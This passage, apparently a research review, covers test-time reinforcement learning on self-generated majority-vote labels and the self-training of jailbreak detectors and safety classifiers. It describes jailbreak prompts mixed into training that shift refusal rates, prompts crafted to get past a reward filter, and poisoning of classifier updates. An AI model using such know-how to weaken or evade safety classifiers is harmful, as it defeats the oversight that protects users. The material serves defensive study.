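The maths gains were large and carried over to maths problems the models had not trained on. On MATH-500, the 7B model improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers. The gains on GPQA were much smaller. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the two smaller models started close to that.

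### How voting strengthens the leading answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the leading one with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−s). In its simplest form, without the division by the standard deviation, an update that rewards the leading answer raises s by

step size × q(1 − q)

With a step size of 1 and q = 60%, one update raises q to 66%, and ten updates raise it to 89%. The ten updates improve the model if the leading answer is correct, but if the correct answer is the one that started at 40%, they reduce its probability to 11%.

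Whether training helps overall depends on how often the majority answer is right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of seven questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of three others. Ten updates on each question raise its average accuracy from 54% to 66%. If only three questions start at 60% and seven start at 40%, the same training lowers average accuracy from 46% to 34%.

In the favourable case, accuracy can approach 70%, the share of questions where the original majority was right, but can't exceed it. The 7B model's result on AIME 2024 fits this pattern. Its pseudo-labels were 37% accurate at the start, and its single-solution accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. However, the limit assumes that training on a question changes only the answer to that question. A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can correct the majority answer to another.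 On AMC, the 1.5B model's final accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for the success on AIME, where most pseudo-labels were wrong at first. A wrong solution should receive a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. The model's wrong answers varied so much that 92% of the rewards were correct when only 37% of the labels were.

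That figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose that 4 of 64 solutions share one wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 58 each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer becomes the label, and 58 of the 64 rewards (91%) are correct. But only the four solutions that match the label get a positive advantage, about +3.9. The two correct solutions get −0.26, the same as the other 58. An update on this question therefore makes the shared wrong answer more likely.

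### Two ways for a majority to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong pseudo-labels. The first, population-majority bias, occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong. The second, finite-rollout variation, occurs when the most likely answer is right but loses the vote because the sample is finite.

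They analyse questions with two possible answers. If each solution is correct with probability ρ, and the model writes m independent solutions, then

chance that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, so enough samples nearly eliminate the sampling error. But when the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, the majority answer can be right only through sampling error, so more samples make a correct label less likely. The table gives the probability that the majority answer is wrong.

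| Solutions sampled | Correct answer has 60% | Correct answer has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

Over a set of questions, the error rate of the labels therefore approaches the share of questions whose most likely answer is wrong. The votes alone don't show which questions those are, because a consistently wrong model produces the same lopsided vote as a consistently right one.

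In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on its own majority answers to the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was only 0.8%. These pseudo-labels were nearly all wrong throughout training. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Image models that minimise entropy can collapse in the same way.

That model had almost no accuracy to lose, but on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, TTRL cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Across five models and six sets of questions, TTRL either collapsed or left the model less accurate than before in 7 of 30 cases. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Reporting the best accuracy reached during training would have hidden some of these failures.

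Their results also suggest that much of the largest gains reported by Zuo and colleagues may have come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly, rather than from better reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned version, which its developers had already trained to answer questions in the expected form, started at 73.2% and rose only to 77.9%. Before the training, the original model did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%). Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training on those problems cut the average to 624.

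Wang and colleagues proposed a method that targets the sampling error. It trains on pairs of solutions, one that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't, and tends to make smaller updates when the vote is close. Once all the model's answers to a question agree, the method stores those solutions and retrains on them if the majority answer later changes. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 cases. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 45.3%.

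The new method can't correct a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers, because it counts a decisive vote as reliable. The store may also preserve such an answer. In both of the AIME 2025 runs where TTRL collapsed, the new method collapsed too.

### Checking answers by running code

Correcting a wrong majority answer requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) get that information by running code. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues report that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, so outside checks should help most on those problems.

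In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model reads each solution and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets several votes instead of one. For example, suppose a verified solution gets five votes. A wrong answer with 12 solutions, one of them verified, gets 11 + 5 = 16 votes. The correct answer has only 6 solutions, but if 3 are verified, it gets 3 + 15 = 18 votes and becomes the pseudo-label.

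Verification improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the five-point gain amounts to one and a half questions. Within MATH-500, the gain was 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2 points on the hardest. With 16 solutions per question, verification reached 20.0% on AIME, still above TTRL with 64. This fits the analysis of the two errors, since extra samples can't overturn a wrong majority the way checking can.

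The second model's judgements were right only about 73% of the time, so its approval adds votes instead of deciding the label. When Liao and colleagues ignored unverified solutions, the results were less reliable. Using a verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters was worse than using none, and lowered average accuracy from 15.7% to 14.3%. This verifier often copied the proposed answer into its program and printed it, so even a wrong answer could pass the check.

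Another experiment used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a logic solver as the tool. The untrained model got 52.1% right. TTRL lowered this to 48.6%, while training with verification raised it to 78.5%. The improvement depends on having a tool that can test an answer, and no program can test in the same way whether a chat message is harmful.

### Finer-grained rewards

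Without a tool, a method can try to extract more information from the solutions themselves. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote keeps only one answer from dozens of solutions and discards the other answers, including any that are correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it passes a strict test of agreement, and also labels some answers as probably wrong.

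*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different paper from the one by Wu and colleagues) introduced SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's confidence. SCOPE measures confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities favour a few words at each point in a solution, averaged within each step and then across the steps. Two high-confidence solutions with a weight of 16 each would beat three low-confidence ones with a weight of 10 each, by 32 to 30.

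SCOPE also divides the solutions into subgroups and labels each subgroup using a separate random sample of the votes. Different subgroups can therefore reward different answers, which keeps the model from settling on one answer too early. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size automatically to balance agreement against variety.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, these changes raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 25.4% to 30.7%, so more than two thirds were still wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% with TTRL to 22.5% with SCOPE. SCOPE beat TTRL in 15 of 16 comparisons; the exception was a small loss for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. Because the confidence comes from the same model as the answers, the weighting strengthens any mistake the model is confident about.

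### Harmful prompts among the maths questions

A deployed language model should refuse some of the requests it receives. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) examined how TTRL affects refusals when harmful requests arrive among maths questions.

Khattar and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For every ten problems in the AMC maths set, they added six jailbreak prompts, so three in every eight prompts were harmful. The jailbreak prompts came from one of three collections, the last of which other researchers had tuned specifically to break Llama-3-8B. After training, they tested each model on other prompts from the same collection, and another language model judged whether each response was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after training.

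| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Training on the maths questions alone had changed most of these rates by only a few points, so the added prompts caused most of the difference. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do with such prompts. A model that usually refuses will refuse more often, and one that usually complies, like Qwen-1.5B on the third collection, may comply more often.

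The table only partly supports that rule. Qwen-0.5B initially complied with 74% of the prompts in the third collection and ended up complying with none, while Llama-8B started at 90% and barely changed. Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the program taking the last token of each response as its answer, which suits maths solutions. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful responses vary widely.

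In this setting, TTRL strengthens the most common ending, which may not come from the most common behaviour. Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply with a harmful request and 17 refuse. If 12 of the refusals end with the same word, and no ending is shared by more than five of the harmful responses, the refusals' ending becomes the pseudo-label. The update then rewards refusal, although most of the responses complied.

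Maths performance fell as refusals increased. Khattar and colleagues trained for longer when they added prompts, so that each model still saw about the same number of maths questions. The table gives accuracy on AMC.

| Model | Before training | Maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
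| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Every model gained less than it did from maths alone, and the Llama models often finished below where they started. In the training logs, they reused stock phrases whatever the question. Llama-1B, for example, often called a question a classic problem and answered 0.

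Harmless prompts had a similar effect. When Khattar and colleagues instead added 50 ordinary requests from the UltraFeedback collection, Llama-3B scored only 16.9% on maths, lower than with any of the harmful collections. The harmful content is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A more likely cause is that open-ended requests have no short final answer, so a vote on the last token rewards a response's wording rather than its quality.

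Training on the harmless requests also weakened refusals. Harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, from 27% to 38% in Qwen-0.5B, 22% to 25% in Qwen-1.5B, 9% to 22% in Llama-1B, 4% to 20% in Llama-3B and 1% to 3% in Llama-8B. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more likely to follow harmful ones too. They didn't test that explanation separately, but earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. An operator's model could therefore become less safe even if nobody attacks it.

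A simple filter gives no reward when the majority answer isn't a number, which should restrict learning to the maths questions. Khattar and colleagues report testing this with ordinary jailbreak prompts on only one model, Qwen-0.5B, and it worked. They also found that specially designed prompts could get past the filter and make some models more harmful. Even when the filter works, it excludes every request without a numerical answer, which is most of what a general assistant receives.

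These results come from small models and one maths set of about 80 problems. Some measurements also vary between experiments, so changes of a few points mean little. For example, Llama-1B's initial rate of harmful responses on the third collection was 18% in one test and 0% in another, presumably because the test prompts differed. Each model also went through its prompts more than 20 times, whereas a service that learns from live traffic might use each prompt only once. Zuo and colleagues left the study of learning from a continuous stream to future work. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines the security of models that learn from their conversations, where one user can supply many related prompts in a row.

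## Safety classifiers retrained on their own labels

Many operators use a separate classifier to screen prompts for jailbreaks before a language model answers them. The classifier needs frequent retraining because people keep finding and sharing new wordings that get around a model's safety rules. It is usually much smaller than the language model, so an operator can retrain it far more often.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

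*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-training can keep a jailbreak classifier up to date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from users of a public chatbot. Each jailbreak combined a reusable wording with a harmful request. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers simulated daily use by drawing ten wordings a day from a website where people voted on jailbreaks, favouring those with many or fast-growing votes.

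Their detector was a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters. Only the first month of prompts had human labels. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next one on all the data collected so far. The original human labels therefore stayed in the training data, whereas most test-time adaptation has no such labels to keep the model from drifting.

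A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, the detectors caught these shares of jailbreaks at two false-alarm rates (the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged):

| Detector | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
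| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut the misses from 42 in every 1,000 jailbreaks to 3, and human labels would have added nothing.

The task was easier than it would be in most services, though, because about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. If the detector labelled prompts at the 0.1% setting, only about 0.5% of its "jailbreak" labels would be wrong. In a service where one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts would produce 997 correct "jailbreak" labels and 999 wrong ones. The experiment doesn't cover retraining when half the "jailbreak" labels are wrong, which is a much harder problem.

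An operator would also need labelled benign prompts from current traffic to find the threshold that gives a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated benign prompts may give a very different rate on real users' prompts.

### When self-labels were not enough

Self-training worked less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The detector could no longer reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so Piet and colleagues compared the detectors at higher rates.

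| Human labels at the start | Retraining on self-labels | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Never | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Never | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| One week | Every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |

When the detector started with one week of labels, the benefit of self-training at a 0.3% false alarm rate shrank as retraining became less frequent, and disappeared at intervals of two months. At a 1% false alarm rate, every self-trained version did worse than the detector that never changed. A detector retrained on true labels still caught at least 99.6% of jailbreaks in all these cases, so the self-trained detector could have learned the new jailbreaks if its labels had been better. The interval mattered less when the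 detector started with a month of labels, and monthly retraining then did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining each week on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. At a 1% false alarm rate, the resulting detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when they used all the data and 98.0% without retraining. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to have changed, but the detector's own labels for them are also the most likely to be wrong. The entropy filters used with image models do the opposite and drop uncertain inputs.

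Freezing most of the network didn't make self-training safer. When Piet and colleagues retrained only a last layer on top of a frozen model, self-labels lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 96.4% to 95.6%. True labels raised it to 99.9%, so the frozen features separated the classes almost perfectly and the self-labels caused the drop.

Small differences in these tests may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only the main comparison, ten times, and the fixed detector's result still had a margin of plus or minus two percentage points. The gap between retraining on self-labels and on true labels after a one-week start is more convincing because it appears at every interval and at both false-alarm rates.

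### Slow drift and attackers who do not adapt

Piet and colleagues attribute their main result to slow drift. Each day they recorded the fixed detector's lowest confidence score for any jailbreak, and this score fell only gradually over the months. Weekly retraining could therefore add new jailbreaks to the training data while the detector still labelled nearly all of them correctly.

This resembles gradual self-training, except that a new jailbreak wording appears on a particular day and then spreads, rather than developing from an old one in tiny steps. The method therefore depends on the detector recognising a new wording when it first appears, presumably because it resembles earlier ones. Repetition also helps, because the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks used only 74 wordings, each repeated about 40 times with different harmful requests. A detector that recognised a new wording once therefore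 usually recognised it many times.

The detector did much worse on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful responses, it caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other. If such attacks became common, it would label most of them benign and then train on those labels.

The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. It covers only single messages written by people, whose wording works for many harmful requests. The drift in the data therefore comes mostly from people trying to get past the language model, and nobody was trying to corrupt the detector's labels. When Piet and colleagues write that self-training avoids "poisoning", they mean damage from the detector's own mistakes.

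The 99.7% result is good evidence that self-training can follow this kind of drift, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform against hostile senders. Kloft and Laskov's bound on an attacker with a limited share of the traffic doesn't cover this case, because they proved it for a moving average and not for a fine-tuned language model.

### Judging prompts by their effects

When an attack looks completely new, self-training needs labels from another source. Piet and colleagues built a second detector, the active monitor, that does not rely on a prompt's resemblance to earlier jailbreaks. It takes prompts that have already drawn a harmful response and checks whether the same wording also gets a test model to answer a range of other harmful requests. If it does, the wording is probably a reusable jailbreak. This is the closest equivalent here to checking a maths answer by running code.

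At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts because it isn't designed to detect failed ones. It did far better than the self-trained detector on the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, catching 79% and 51% of those that produced harmful responses.

The monitor's mistakes have different causes from the detector's. Some false alarms occurred because the tool that judges responses mistook ordinary text with sensitive words for harmful content. Others came from harmful requests that the test model answered without any jailbreak. The monitor also found 75% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses but that the self-trained detector had missed, so it supplies new information.

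But the monitor's false-alarm rate is too high for automatic labelling. If one prompt in 1,000 were an effective jailbreak, more than 90% of flagged prompts would be benign. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to bring possible new attacks to human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training data. They did not test retraining on the monitor's labels.

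### Harmful and benign prototypes

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a prototype-based detector but did not update it during use. This kind of detector seems well suited to updating from traffic, because an operator could move its prototypes without retraining a network.

They first fine-tuned a text encoder on labelled examples so that harmful inputs have similar features and differ from benign ones. They then grouped the features of each class into between 4 and 12 clusters and used the cluster averages as prototypes. For a new input, let d_h be the distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest benign one. The probability that the input is harmful is

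exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

where T controls how sharply the probability responds to the difference in distance. On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts, this detector was 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary classifier on the same features. It needed about 16,000 labelled examples instead of 52,000, because it has no separate classifier to train. Labels are still necessary for the encoder, the prototypes and the threshold.

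Accuracy fell sharply when Qiu and Li moved detectors between four datasets without adapting them. On average, the prototype detector missed 26% of harmful inputs and flagged 33% of benign ones. The ordinary classifier missed 17% and flagged 47%.

Error rates like these would ruin a simple prototype update. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, about 98% of the inputs labelled harmful would be benign, and training on them would pull the harmful prototypes towards ordinary prompts. To update safely from unlabelled traffic, the detector would need far more reliable labels, perhaps from a separate check such as the active monitor followed by human review. It would also need a limit on how far each sender could move a prototype, and recent labelled prompts to reset the threshold after each update.

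Adding a new prototype for each new cluster would avoid distorting the existing prototypes. But the detector classifies each input by its nearest prototype, so one wrongly labelled cluster would immediately change the decisions for every input close to it. Face recognition systems that updated their own templates and compared each face with the closest stored sample had the same weakness.

### Monitoring for unseen kinds of attack

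Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, leave the classifier alone and ask whether a series of attack prompts comes from a known attack method. Their monitor, Persist-3, uses the features that the protected language model computes from each prompt. For each known method, it measures how far the prompt's features lie from that method's usual range and compares this distance with those of n stored calibration prompts:

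p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration prompts, a new prompt further away than all of them gets p = 0.01. The monitor averages −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method, and keeps the lowest average. A prompt from a known method adds about 1 to the sum being averaged for that method, while one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. The alarm goes off only if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, which means that no single known method fits the recent prompts. Switching from one known method to another should not trigger it.

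Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unseen. Persist-3 detected the switch to an unseen method in 45.8% of cases. A comparison detector that accumulates evidence over the entire stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method, and both rarely raised one when the stream switched between known methods.

The more a new attack method differed from the most similar known one, the better the monitor detected it, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. The monitor could therefore complement self-training, which works best on new attacks that resemble old ones. However, the test streams contained only attack prompts. In ordinary traffic, benign prompts may also look unlike every known attack, so an operator would have to separate the suspicious prompts first.

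The monitor's calibration data stay fixed during use. To add a newly detected attack method, Qian and colleagues propose, but did not test, collecting fresh labelled examples after the alarm and leaving out the prompts that triggered it. Those prompts were selected because they looked unusual, so they don't represent the new method fairly. The labels record whether each attack succeeded, and their guarantee applies to later predictions of that outcome.

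An alarm shows only that the prompts are unfamiliar. If the operator automatically added them as a known method, similar prompts would stop raising alarms even if the classifier had not learned to block them.

### What deployers have published

Two companies have described how they update deployed safety classifiers, and neither relies on the classifier's own labels. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To find new jailbreaks, Anthropic rewards people who report them, uses outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers on traffic afterwards. It then uses language models to write variations on a reported jailbreak and trains a new classifier on those variations.

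Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same exercise, so attacks from elsewhere might differ more from the training data. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days.

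Using reported attacks avoids self-labelling, but hostile senders can still influence the training data. *Rapid Poison* found that an attacker who corrupts 1% of the training data for this kind of update can make the classifier raise false alarms or miss jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead takes new examples from published datasets and research papers at intervals such as a week or a month, so its updates don't depend on what users send.

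The security company Sangfor makes more direct use of live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has been the company's main way of updating its safety classifier since April 2026. The system takes new attack techniques from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, it also measures how far each conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples. It groups the most distant conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to human reviewers, who decide whether the group is a new threat, a harmless change in use or noise.

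Once reviewers confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 labelled examples, half harmful and half benign, and another step checks the labels. The system uses the deployed classifier's predictions only to identify which examples are difficult for it. It keeps all of those and some of the easy ones, then trains a new classifier from the original base model on the data from every round so far. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can discard it and return to the previous version.

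Self-labels would have been a poor substitute because training on them would have reinforced the original classifier's mistakes on two of the threats. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. On role-playing prompts, it caught nearly all the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the benign ones. After the relevant updates, it caught 99% of the harmful gambling requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the benign role-playing prompts.

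A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples.

Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier that updates itself when prompts look unlike its training data. Two new categories of misinformation never triggered an update because their wording was not unusual. Sangfor's own system can also miss such content, and customers report much of what it misses.

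Sangfor could remove the human check and let every unusual group start an update. Ming and colleagues keep the check because they believe it makes the process "hard to poison", but they did not test this with an attack.
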